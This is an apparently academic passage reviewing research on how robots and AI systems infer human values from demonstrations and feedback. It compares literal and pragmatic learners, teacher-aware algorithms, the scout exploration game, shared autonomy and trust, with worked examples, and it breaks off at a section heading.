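People change their behaviour when they want an observer to learn. In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, asked online participants to move around a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or make them lose two points, which gives eight possible reward functions, and participants knew which one applied. Half of them only had to reach the goal. The others also earned a bonus if another person could learn from watching them which colours were safe. These teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and looped back more, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. In a simpler experiment with three possible goals, teachers more often took the path that ruled out the other goals. They also swerved on the way to one goal, which the researchers' model of teaching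 had not predicted.

A standard IRL algorithm recovered the reward function better from the teachers' walks than from those of people who were not teaching, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching. This agrees with the kitchen simulations.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested whether human observers learn more when they believe that a person is teaching. They showed people the recorded walks and told some of them that the walker was trying to communicate. Watching a teacher instead of a non-teacher multiplied the odds of judging a colour correctly by about 1.5. Being told that the walker was communicating multiplied them by only 1.14, though it raised observers' confidence at least as much as watching a teacher did. There was no clear sign that being told this harmed the judgements of people who watched a non-teacher, although a strict pragmatic model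 predicts that it would.

The participants in these studies taught other people because someone asked and paid them to. There is less evidence about how people teach machines. In what Malik and colleagues call a very preliminary pilot, 12 people, most with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told them which robot was a "student" that expected lessons and which was an "observer" that did not. Success rates were similar with two, three or four recipes, and the student did clearly better only with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to eliminate wrong recipes as fast as possible. If that is typical, people may teach a machine whether or not it is built to expect lessons.

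### Which mistake is worse

A designer who cannot tell whether users will teach has to choose a machine anyway. Suppose the machine in the grass example must later decide whether to cut across the lawn. Crossing is worth 3 if the grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and going round is worth 0. After a pavement walk, the literal machine still gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3, so it expects 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 from crossing, and it crosses. The pragmatic machine goes round. Both cross if they have seen the person do so. Averaged over the two equally likely cases, the pairs earn:

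| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

The pragmatic machine is in both the best pair and the worst. Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game where the two players share one payoff. Write U(human, machine) for that payoff. The proof needs three facts. The literal machine is the best reply to the literal human, the pragmatic machine is the best reply to the pedagogic human, and the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal machine as the literal human does. Then:

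1. U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pragmatic machine is the best reply to a pedagogic human.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because teaching a literal machine does no worse than ignoring it.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), because the literal machine is the best reply to a literal human.

So it is never worse for a machine to take a teacher literally than to look for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. This holds for many kinds of human irrationality, as long as teaching does no harm on average. Milli and Dragan suggest that a literal machine may therefore be the safer choice.

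That is right if safer means having the better worst case, but the literal machine does not necessarily earn more on average. In the grass example, the pragmatic machine gains 0.5 with every pedagogic human and loses 0.25 with every literal one, so it does better on average if more than a third of people teach. A designer therefore needs some estimate of how people behave to choose between the two machines.

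### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan looked for that evidence in the coloured-tile data, which came from an experiment with 60 participants and eight reward functions. They took their models of people from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, and used the settings that had best matched the participants' behaviour. The model of a pedagogic human adds a bonus to the ordinary reward whenever a step raises a literal observer's belief in the true reward function. Each machine inferred the most probable of the eight functions from a demonstration, and Milli and Dragan scored it by how often it was right.

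As the theory predicts, a pragmatic machine watching non-teachers did significantly worse than a literal machine watching teachers. Surprisingly, the literal machine also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when both watched teachers, though the difference was not significant. Teaching should have suited the pragmatic machine, which did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. The real teachers must have differed from the model in some way that affected the pragmatic machine more.

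Some of the people in the teaching group may not really have taught. The literal model better described 89.7% of those who only had to reach the goal, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. The effect was the same when each simulated person could switch between the two styles from step to step, at rates estimated for each participant.

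This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic machine with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. A plausible example is a teacher who runs out of patience and skips one safe colour. A literal machine would infer little from the omission, but a pragmatic machine that assumes a thorough lesson would treat it as evidence that the colour is dangerous.

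### Better predictions and worse inferences

A more accurate model of people does not always help a machine infer their reward function. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' steps far better than either model alone, but a machine that used the mixture inferred the reward function no more accurately.

They give a small example to show that a model can predict people's choices better but infer their goals less well. Nine people each demonstrate one of two goals by choosing among three routes. Of the three people with goal A, two take route 1 and one takes route 2. Of the six with goal B, two take route 2 and four take route 3. One model of people matches these frequencies exactly. Another matches them for goal A but reverses them for goal B, making route 2 twice as common as route 3. The first model gives the observed choices four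 times the probability that the second does.

Suppose we now use the models to infer people's goals, starting with equal belief in A and B. Routes 1 and 3 reveal the goal under both models, so only route 2 matters. In the accurate model, people with either goal take route 2 a third of the time, so seeing someone take it leaves the probability of goal B at 1/2. In the inaccurate model, that probability rises to 2/3. Two of the three people who took route 2 had goal B, so the inaccurate model does better. The probabilities it gives to the three true goals multiply to 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the accurate model.

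The example depends on a wrong starting belief. Goal B is twice as common as goal A among these nine people, and a machine that knew this would do better with the accurate model. In the tile experiment, each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions, so equal starting beliefs were correct and can't explain the result. More likely, both models were wrong about people in different ways. Most of what a model has to predict about a walk, such as how much someone dawdles, may have little to do with the reward function. A model can predict all of that better and still be wrong about the few steps that distinguish one reward function from another.

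### A ceiling on what a literal machine can learn

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac answered the objection by pointing to a failure of the literal machine that the ranking does not show. In their block-building task, both possible shapes have four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs two blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the last. A correct block scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1.

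A literal human who wants the wide shape always places the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does so half the time, since both positions are equally good. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side, a literal robot's belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the human never errs. With b = 1/2 it gives 2/3, as in the grass example, because in both cases the observed action is the only good one for one goal and one of two good ones for the other. More generally, if an action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m for the alternative, a literal robot's belief in the true goal can be at most m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b)).

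With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.33. Suppose the human wants the wide shape. If they place a block at the side, the robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts the last block on top. If they place a block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side. Either way, the robot completes the tall shape, and the human cannot prevent it. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the human cannot correct it in time.

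Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, removes the ceiling with one round of reasoning. For b = 0.2 it works as follows:

1. It works out what a literal robot would believe after each human move. The wide shape has a probability of 0.33 after a block at the side and 0 after a block on top.
2. It assumes that this literal robot chooses its own block slightly at random. With beta = 1 for the robot, it places the last block at the side with probability 0.34 after the human has done so, and with probability 0.88 after the human has built on top.
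3. It calculates what each move would then earn. A human who wants the tall shape expects 1.32 from a block at the side and 1.76 from one on top. A human who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 from a block at the side and −0.24 from one on top.
4. Someone who wants the tall shape should therefore build on top, so a block at the side can only mean the wide shape. The pragmatic robot's belief in it goes to 1, and it places the last block at the side.

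The reasoning gives the same answer for any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1, but it relies on the small randomness in step 2. If the imagined literal robot always took its best action, then at b = 0.2 both moves would give the human the same payoff and neither would convey any information. The reasoning also requires that the human rarely err. With the same payoffs, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side is 0.71 if the human's beta is 5, but only 0.31 if it is 1, in which case the robot builds the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that, for starting beliefs below 1/3, the reliability required of the human grows exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more consistent.

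They prove that the method finds an optimal pair of policies in the games mentioned earlier, which they call action-separable. In these games, every goal has moves that indicate only that goal, and using these moves doesn't reduce the reward. The algorithm checks both conditions and reports failure if either does not hold. The problem remains open for games in which one move is best for several goals and so only partly reveals the goal.

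The validation consists of calculations for the block example across a range of starting beliefs and values of beta. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty as the human became more reliable, even from a starting belief of 0.01. No people took part, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that anyone would place blocks this way.

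Milli and Dragan's ranking also survives in the block example. Suppose 20% of people really do want the wide shape and nobody makes mistakes. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% |
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with literal humans because half of those who want the tall shape happen to place their block at the side, and the robot interprets this as a request for the wide shape. In this example, it does better on average only if more than half of people teach.

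In their reply, Lazarski and Fisac therefore leave the misspecification problem unsolved and argue for a different standard. The literal robot always fails everyone who wants the less expected shape, and nothing they do can help. People who haven't learned how the pragmatic robot interprets their moves also get the wrong shape, but they can get the right one once they learn. This is an advantage for someone who uses the same machine every day, but much less of one for someone who uses it once or never finds out why it keeps building the wrong thing.

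### Adapting to the person or training them

A machine that could tell who was teaching would not have to assume in advance that everyone is teaching or that no one is. Ho, Cushman and colleagues simulated an observer that starts out uncertain whether a demonstrator means to communicate. It learned more from the walks of people who were teaching than from the walks of people who were not, and it also rated the teachers as more likely to be teaching. Milli and Dragan's mixture model had less success with the same kind of data, possibly because one short walk gives little evidence of the walker's intentions.

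More time with a person should help, but a machine also has to use what it learns about them. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave three language models from 2025 (GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) building instructions from two speakers. Pragmatic Pia left out a colour or a number only when the context supplied it. Literal Lisa left details out even when the natural guess was wrong, as it was in eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. After building each structure, the models learned whether it was correct. All three gave lower confidence ratings to structures built from Lisa's incomplete instructions than to those built from Pia's.

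In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. With Pia, guessing earns 10 points and asking earns 5. With Lisa, guessing loses 3.3 points on average and asking still earns 5. The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa and not Pia, but the models either asked too many questions regardless of the speaker or guessed when they should have asked. Their ratings showed that they could tell the speakers apart, but they did not reliably use this difference to decide when to ask.

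Milli and Dragan propose helping people teach better. If a literal machine learns well from good teachers, this may be easier than building a machine that guesses when people are teaching. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, tried this with 20 novices and a robot arm that learns to imitate demonstrations. Ten practised with an augmented-reality headset that showed where to move, how to grip and how fast to go. The other ten practised the same number of times without these cues. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without help, and the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's set.

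All the demonstrations completed the task, but the robots learned very different amounts from them. Policies trained on the coached group's demonstrations had success rates that were, on average, 63 percentage points higher when handling blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task. Two months later, with no further practice, the coached group was still ahead by 24 points on a task with an obstacle and 39 points on picking up fruit.

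These novices learned to teach in almost the opposite way from the teachers on the coloured tiles, who had helped their observers by adding variety and detours. The robot copied actions without inferring a reward function, and in simulation it learned best when every demonstration followed the same path, grip and timing. People's natural way of teaching suits an observer who is trying to work out their reasons. A machine that learns differently may need a different kind of lesson, which its users will have to be taught to give.

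## Communicative learning and alignment in both directions

The human in an assistance game knows what the robot believes, but someone using a real robot usually has to guess. Yuan and Zhu's account of communicative learning includes such guesses in the model, and either side can send a message to correct the other's guesses. A machine might therefore learn more from people if it told them what it had learned so far.

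### Six minds

Yuan and Zhu describe a teacher and a student, each of whom may be a person or a machine. In value alignment, the person is usually the teacher and the machine the student. Each has knowledge of the world, a utility function that scores outcomes, and rules for changing its beliefs when a message arrives. Each also keeps an estimate of the other's mind. Adding what the two share and the world itself makes six "minds" in total. Suppose that someone who dislikes sugar is teaching a robot to make tea:

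| Mind | In the tea example |
|---|---|
| The world as it is | There is sugar in the blue tin |
| The teacher's mind | The person wants no sugar |
| The student's mind | The robot gives "no sugar" a probability of 1/2 |
| The teacher's estimate of the student | The person thinks the robot already knows |
| The student's estimate of the teacher | The robot thinks the person knows it is unsure |
| The common mind | Both know that the kettle is on, and each knows that the other knows |

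Suppose a robot is making tea for a person who doesn't want sugar. The person doesn't mention sugar because they think the robot already knows their preference. The robot thinks the person knows it is unsure, so it takes their silence to mean that sugar is fine. The tea comes out sweet because each is wrong about what the other knows, and either could have prevented this with one sentence.

The common mind affects what a message means. Yuan and Zhu borrow an example from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which two friends are walking to a library and one points at some bicycles outside. If both know that one of the bicycles belongs to the other friend's former boyfriend, the gesture may mean "he's inside, so perhaps we should skip it". If both know that one of the bicycles was recently stolen from the other friend, it means something different. Without this shared knowledge, the other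 friend would be puzzled.

Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The teacher chooses a message, using their own knowledge and their estimate of the student. The choice is Boltzmann-rational, with a message's helpfulness as its value.
2. The student updates its belief about the subject, and its estimate of what the teacher now thinks it knows.
3. The student may reply, for instance with a question.
4. Both revise their estimates of each other in the light of the reply.

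The student's new belief b′ in step 2 follows

b′(theta) ∝ b(theta) × P(message | theta, what the teacher thinks the student knows)

This is Bayes' rule with one extra condition. A student who ignores the teacher's intentions leaves out that last condition and assumes the teacher would have sent any listener the same message.

These equations have no separate variable for the common mind, so the formalism largely assumes shared understanding without explaining how a person and a machine reach it. Yuan and Zhu also assume that both sides cooperate and do not deceive each other. They take the mutual reasoning no further than a student who models the teacher, partly because experiments suggest that people rarely reason much more deeply than that.

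### Three levels of awareness

Yuan and Zhu use the framework to sort existing learning methods by how much each side takes the other into account. One of their examples is learning a threshold. A thermostat, for instance, might have to learn, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees at which someone starts to find a room too warm.

At level 0, the person teaching doesn't choose examples to help the student. If the thermostat is given the person's verdicts on random temperatures and sets its threshold at the lowest temperature they call too warm, it needs about 300 verdicts for a 95% chance of being close enough. If it picks the temperatures itself, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in seven questions. Yuan and Zhu still count this as level 0, because the person only answers.

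At level 1, a helpful teacher chooses the examples, but the student doesn't know this. A person who knows how the thermostat learns can tell it that the threshold temperature is too warm. The thermostat then learns the right threshold from one example, without reasoning about the person.

At level 2, the student also takes into account that the teacher is helpful. In teacher-aware active learning, for example, the student asks questions and expects the teacher to choose each answer for its effect on what the student does next.

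Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is at level 0. Yuan and Zhu put CIRL at level 1, based on the instructive demonstrations in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid experiment. Level 1 is right for that experiment, because the robot ran a standard IRL algorithm. In an optimal solution to the full game, however, the robot's policy takes account of the human's teaching, which would put CIRL at level 2.

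In the terms of the previous section, level 0 pairs a literal human with a literal machine, level 1 a pedagogic human with a literal machine, and level 2 a pedagogic human with a pragmatic machine. The levels omit the pairing of a literal human with a pragmatic machine, which Milli and Dragan rank worst. Leaving it out makes each step up the levels look like an improvement.

### How one number can identify a set

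Yuan and Zhu show what level 2 can add with a guessing game. The teacher has one of four sets in mind and can only name numbers that belong to it:

- {1, 2, 3}
- {4, 5, 6}
- {4, 5}
- {1, 2, 4, 6}

Suppose it is {4, 5}. Both of its numbers also belong to {4, 5, 6}, so no number the teacher names can rule out the larger set. A student who hears random members of the set can only notice that 6 never comes up. Each number has a probability of 1/2 if the set is {4, 5} and 1/3 if it is {4, 5, 6}. Once a 5 has eliminated {1, 2, 4, 6}, the probability of {4, 5} after n numbers is

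1 / (1 + (2/3)^n)

It takes eight numbers for this to pass 95%, and it never reaches 1.

A student who knows that the teacher is helpful can reason as follows:

1. Only {1, 2, 3} contains 3, so a helpful teacher would always use 3 for that set.
2. The numbers 1 and 2 are therefore free to identify {1, 2, 4, 6}.
3. The teacher then doesn't need 6 for that set, so 6 can identify {4, 5, 6}.
4. That leaves 4 and 5 for {4, 5}.

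With this code, the student is certain after hearing a single 4, even though three of the four sets contain it.

The code requires more mutual reasoning than the formalism includes. If a student assumes the teacher is addressing a literal student, the student expects the teacher to say 5 every time to convey {4, 5} and half the time to convey {4, 5, 6}, since 5 and 6 each leave a literal student with two candidates. On hearing 5, the student therefore gives {4, 5} a probability of only 2/3. It takes a second round of the same reasoning for 5 to identify the set with certainty.

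Yuan and Zhu had pairs of neural networks develop such codes through practice. They trained the teacher while keeping the student fixed, then did the reverse, and repeated this until the pair stopped improving. Each phase could add a step to the chain of reasoning. In number games not used in training, the pairs identified the right set 99.1% of the time with four candidates and 93.0% with seven. But few of these games required long chains. Only 3% had a target two steps down the chain, whereas {4, 5} in the example is three steps down.

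The two networks also learned the code together, so they were bound to agree on it. A person might easily say 6 to convey {1, 2, 4, 6}, since that would be truthful and fairly informative. The student in the example would then be certain that the set was {4, 5, 6}.

### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

A machine that is learning how much someone cares about several goals can't list every possible answer, as a learner can in the number game. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) gives an algorithm for such cases. At each step, the teacher picks from a small batch of examples the one expected to bring the learner's parameters closest to the true ones. An ordinary learner slightly adjusts its parameters to fit the chosen example better. A teacher-aware learner does the same, then adjusts them again towards values that would explain why a helpful teacher chose this example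 over the others.

In most of Yuan and Zhu's simulations, the teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 steps, while the ordinary learner had made only limited progress by then. The teacher-aware learner did better even when it saw just one of the examples the teacher had passed over. It also learned faster from human teachers, who picked arrows on a map to show it which tiles were rewarding.

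The teacher-aware learner provably converges at least as fast as the ordinary one, up to a small error, when three conditions hold. The teacher must follow the assumed selection rule, learning from the best example must bring the learner closer to the truth than learning from the second best, and the learner must assume that the teacher chooses very reliably (a large beta). As beta grows, the second adjustment shrinks towards zero, and the proof uses this to ensure that the adjustment doesn't overshoot. The proof does not establish how much awareness helps.

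The algorithm also worked with a hostile teacher who picked unhelpful examples, but Yuan and Zhu had to make beta negative for this. Using the algorithm therefore requires knowing which kind of teacher the learner has.

### Three scouts and a commander

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) adapted this algorithm for robots that learn from people during a task. In its Scout Exploration Game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles to find a safe path from one corner to the opposite one. On the way, they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. The commander knows how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts start by giving each goal 25%.

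In each round, the three scouts each propose a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one. The scouts may also explain their proposals. They then update their shared estimate of the weights and move. They get only one set of proposals per round, so the commander can't steer them by rejecting routes until the right one comes up.

The scouts propose the plan that is best under their current estimate of the weights, which also shows the commander what that estimate is. If all three scouts ignore a suspicious device that matters a great deal, the commander can see that their weights are wrong. The fastest way for the scouts to learn would be to propose the routes they were most unsure about, but Yuan and colleagues decided against this because such proposals could make the scouts look unreliable.

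The study calls this alignment "bidirectional", but the commander's values never change. The scouts' estimate of those values should approach the commander's true weights, and the commander's idea of that estimate should approach what the scouts actually think.

### The literal and pragmatic updates

The scouts update their weights in two stages. The first takes the commander's answer literally, as a judgement on the proposal.

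Let theta be the list of weights. Let f₊ be what the team can expect to achieve on each goal if its plan includes the proposal, and f₋ what it can expect if it doesn't. A Boltzmann-rational commander accepts with probability

p = exp(beta₁ × theta · f₊) / [exp(beta₁ × theta · f₊) + exp(beta₁ × theta · f₋)]

where theta · f₊ multiplies each achievement by its weight and adds up the results. The scouts adjust theta in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the probability of the answer they received. For an acceptance, this direction is

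g(accept) = beta₁ × [f₊ − (p × f₊ + (1 − p) × f₋)]

The first term in the square brackets is what the commander chose, and the part in parentheses is what the scouts expected on average. For a rejection, f₋ replaces the first f₊. With a step size of eta, the literal update is

theta + eta × g(answer)

The second stage assumes that the commander is also teaching. A commander who knows how literal scouts would update, and whose true weights are theta*, should favour answers that bring the scouts' estimate close to theta*:

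q(answer) ∝ exp(−beta₂ × ||theta + eta × g(answer) − theta*||²)

The scouts now look for the theta* that best explains why they received this answer and not another. The logarithm of q changes with theta* at a rate of

2 × beta₂ × eta × [g(answer) − average of g over all possible answers]

where the average weights each answer by q. The terms in theta and theta* cancel because they are the same for every answer. Taking a step of size eta in this direction and adding it to the literal update gives

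theta + eta × g(answer) + 2 × beta₂ × eta² × [g(answer) − average of g]

The scouts need theta* to calculate q but don't know it, so they use the result of the literal update instead. After each update, they also adjust the weights if necessary so that none is negative and they sum to 1.

Suppose there is one scout and two goals, time and resources, which start with equal weights of (0.5, 0.5). If the plan includes the scout's proposal, the team saves time, so f₊ = (1, 0). If it doesn't, the team collects resources, so f₋ = (0, 1). In this example, beta₁ = 1, beta₂ = 5 and eta = 0.2, and the commander accepts the proposal.

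1. Both options are worth 0.5 under the current weights, so p = 0.5. The scout expected (0.5, 0.5) on average and the commander chose (1, 0), so g(accept) = (0.5, −0.5).
2. The literal update adds 0.2 × (0.5, −0.5), which gives weights of (0.60, 0.40). A rejection would have given (0.40, 0.60).
3. The scout uses (0.60, 0.40) as its guess at the truth. Accepting leads exactly there, while rejecting leads to a point at a squared distance of 0.08. The relative probabilities are therefore 1 and exp(−5 × 0.08) = 0.67, so q(accept) is 0.60 and q(reject) is 0.40.
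4. The average of g is 0.60 × (0.5, −0.5) + 0.40 × (−0.5, 0.5), or about (0.10, −0.10). The difference between g(accept) and this average is (0.40, −0.40).
5. The pragmatic term multiplies the difference by 2 × 5 × 0.2² = 0.4, which adds (0.16, −0.16). The final weights are about (0.76, 0.24).

The same acceptance therefore raises the weight on time to 0.60 if the scout takes it literally, and to 0.76 if the scout assumes the commander is teaching.

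In an example this small, a literal scout could reach 0.76 by using a step size of about 0.52 instead of 0.2. With only two answers, the pragmatic term always points the same way as the literal one, so it just makes the scout learn faster. With three scouts and four goals, there are eight combinations of answers, and the pragmatic term can change the direction of the update as well as its size.

The weight on time also varies unexpectedly with beta₂, rising from 0.60 when beta₂ is 0 to about 0.88 when it is 16, then falling to 0.67 when it is 50. It falls because the scout treats its own literal estimate as the truth. If that estimate is right and the commander is a near-perfect teacher, acceptance was almost inevitable, so the scout learns little more from it.

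### What the explanations changed

The experiment compared three groups of students from two Californian universities. For one group, the scouts only proposed routes. For the second, each proposal came with a brief explanation of its main benefit, such as being in the top 1% of routes for saving time. The third group also saw full explanations, which covered the drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. After each round, participants rated their satisfaction, and the system used the ratings to choose the form of later explanations.

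Yuan and colleagues measured alignment with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one. The third column converts the correlation into the share of goal pairs ranked in the right order, ignoring ties.

| Group | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Average playing time |
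|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | about 0.2 | 60% | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | about 0.4 | 70% | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | about 0.5 | 75% | 32.3 minutes |

Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn significantly more, and the benefit was already present a quarter of the way through the game. This fits the theory of assistance games, which predicts that people give better feedback when they know what a machine has inferred so far. Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly in their effect.

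The results in the other direction were different. Participants regularly estimated the weights the scouts were using. Those who saw only proposals had not improved by the end, so watching their actions was not enough to reveal what the scouts had learned. Full explanations helped most, and brief ones helped less and more slowly.

People given full explanations therefore understood the scouts better than people given brief ones, but didn't teach them detectably better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have had too much else to attend to. Alternatively, a rough idea of what the scouts believed may have been enough to pick the best combination of answers, since there were only eight. The full explanations also made the game about ten minutes longer, which is hard to justify if their only purpose is to help the scouts learn.

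Participants' trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so people may have had little reason to distrust them.

### How much the scout study shows

Yuan and colleagues say that these results verify their model of the user, but the experiment was not designed to test it. The scouts used the same learning algorithm, including the pragmatic term, in all three groups. The differences between the groups therefore show the effect of explanations. Measuring the effect of the pragmatic update would have required another group whose scouts learned literally.

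The task was also much easier than learning what someone wants. The researchers assigned each participant a set of weights and displayed it on the screen throughout, so participants didn't have to work out their own priorities or wonder whether the four goals covered everything they cared about. There were only seven possible sets of weights. Four had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources.

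Even so, the scouts' final estimates were fairly rough, since a correlation of 0.5 leaves about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Participants played about 16 rounds and made nearly 50 decisions to accept or reject a route. A learner that knew the seven possibilities could in principle have identified the right one from three yes-or-no answers, though the scouts had the harder job of searching all possible weights.

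The exclusions may also have made the differences between groups look more reliable than they were. Of the 167 students who passed an initial test, Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game and another 13 because their alignment scores were outliers, which left 135, or 45 in each group. Removing people for unusual scores on the main outcome reduces the variation within groups. The effect of explanations was large enough that it probably doesn't depend on these exclusions, but how well the scouts performed for a typical user is less certain. Yuan and colleagues also didn't test whether better alignment improved the team's performance, which they left to future work.

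### When people can see what the robot believes

A robot that shows people its beliefs changes how they behave, so its old model of them may no longer be right. The scouts interpreted the commander's answers the same way whether or not the commander had seen an explanation. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot infers which object the person wants and gradually takes over the movement.

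They first had the robot display the probability it gave to each object, without changing how it learned. When people could see these probabilities, the 25 participants in an online study were more willing to let the robot continue by itself, and the 10 in a laboratory study used the joystick less. Someone who stops steering might have given up, or might be satisfied that the robot is going the right way. The second explanation is much more plausible if the person can see the probabilities.

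Hoegerman and colleagues then changed the robot's model of the person. In the original model, people try to bring the arm closer to their goal with as little effort as possible. The cost of a joystick movement is

change in distance to the goal + size of the movement

and movements with a lower cost are more likely. In the new model, the cost is

change in distance to the goal + displayed probability of the goal × size of the movement

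Effort matters less when the robot thinks the person's goal is unlikely, because the person can see that they need to correct the robot.

Suppose the display shows a probability of 80% for a fork and 20% for a spoon. The person makes a movement of size 1 that brings the arm one unit closer to the spoon and no closer to the fork. With beta = 1, the original model raises the spoon's probability to 40%, so the robot still rates the fork as more likely. The new model raises it to 55%, which makes the spoon more likely. If the person instead pushes towards the fork, the original model raises the fork's probability to 92%, and the new one raises it to only 86%. Someone who can see that the robot already rates the fork as more likely has little reason to push towards it, so the push is weaker evidence for the fork.

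Letting go of the joystick doesn't change these probabilities, because not moving carries no penalty, whatever the goal is. The robot takes more control of the arm the longer the person leaves the joystick alone.

In a final study, 12 people did three kitchen tasks with each of three versions of the robot. One had no display, one had the display but learned in the old way, and one had both the display and the new model. People used the joystick least with the third version in all three tasks, and they rated it as better at predicting their goals. Unlike the scout experiment, this study changed the learning rule while people continued to see the robot's beliefs. However, only 12 people took part, and ten of them had used robots before. The researchers also told people what to do, so the robot only had to identify an object from a short list rather than learn a new preference.

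A robot might also show people how uncertain it is. Zhao's July 2026 Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, argues that current methods expect too much of the people who teach robots, who have to supervise constantly and know exactly where the robot has gone wrong. Zhao's robots share this work by communicating what they can do, estimating their own uncertainty and requesting help. During use, they calibrate their uncertainty from occasional human feedback with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

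Zhao also found that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgements of when they need to step in. A robot may be unsure which of two acceptable routes to take, which hardly matters to the person watching. It may also be confident while heading for the wrong cup, and displaying its uncertainty accurately would not help then. Zhao therefore also calibrates requests for help to what people prefer.

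### Trust in a robot that shares one's priorities

The scout game couldn't show whether better alignment makes people trust robots more, partly because little could go wrong. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues tested this in a riskier setting in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). A person searches a series of buildings that may contain threats. At each one, they can send in an armoured robot first, which is safe but slow, or enter unprotected. A second robot recommends which to do, and the person decides. The value to align is how much the person cares about the searcher's health compared with saving time.

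In simulations, a person trusted a robot's recommendations less when the robot's priorities differed from their own and threats were common. When threats were rare, the difference didn't matter much. Trust was also low when the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious and threats were rare. The robot recommended protection in case there was a threat, but the person judged the advice by whether a threat actually appeared, and usually none did.

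Bhat and colleagues then had 24 students each complete three missions of 40 buildings, 23 of which contained threats. Each mission used a different version of the recommending robot. One assumed that the person shared its fixed priorities. Another learned the person's priorities and used them to predict what the person would do, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third, adaptive version learned the person's priorities and adopted them. Unlike the commanders in the scout game, the participants had their own priorities, which they stated before each mission.

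| | Fixed priorities | Learned but did not adopt | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance, weighted by the person's priorities | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were significant, but the difference in performance was not. Participants still thought they had performed better with the adaptive robot. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people usually had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same whichever robot advised them. On this account, the adaptive robot gained their trust by recommending what they were going to do anyway. Such agreement may make a mission less tiring, but it doesn't show that the advice was good.

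Trust also affects how much a robot can learn from agreement. In Bhat and colleagues' model, a person with trust t accepts a recommendation with probability

t + (1 − t) × p

where p is the probability that they would have chosen the same action without advice. Suppose the robot recommends protection and thinks the person is equally likely to be cautious or in a hurry. A cautious person would have chosen protection anyway with probability 0.9, and a hurried one with probability 0.1. If trust is 0.1 and the person accepts, the robot's belief that they are cautious rises from 0.50 to 0.83. If trust is 0.9, it rises only to 0.52, because a trusting person would probably have accepted in either case.

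After a rejection, the probability that the person is in a hurry rises to 0.90 at both levels of trust. But at a trust of 0.9, even a hurried person rejects the advice only 9% of the time, so the robot rarely gets this evidence. The scouts' update has no term for trust, so if a persuasive explanation led a commander to accept a route, the scouts would treat the acceptance as evidence of the commander's values.

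## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what someone values

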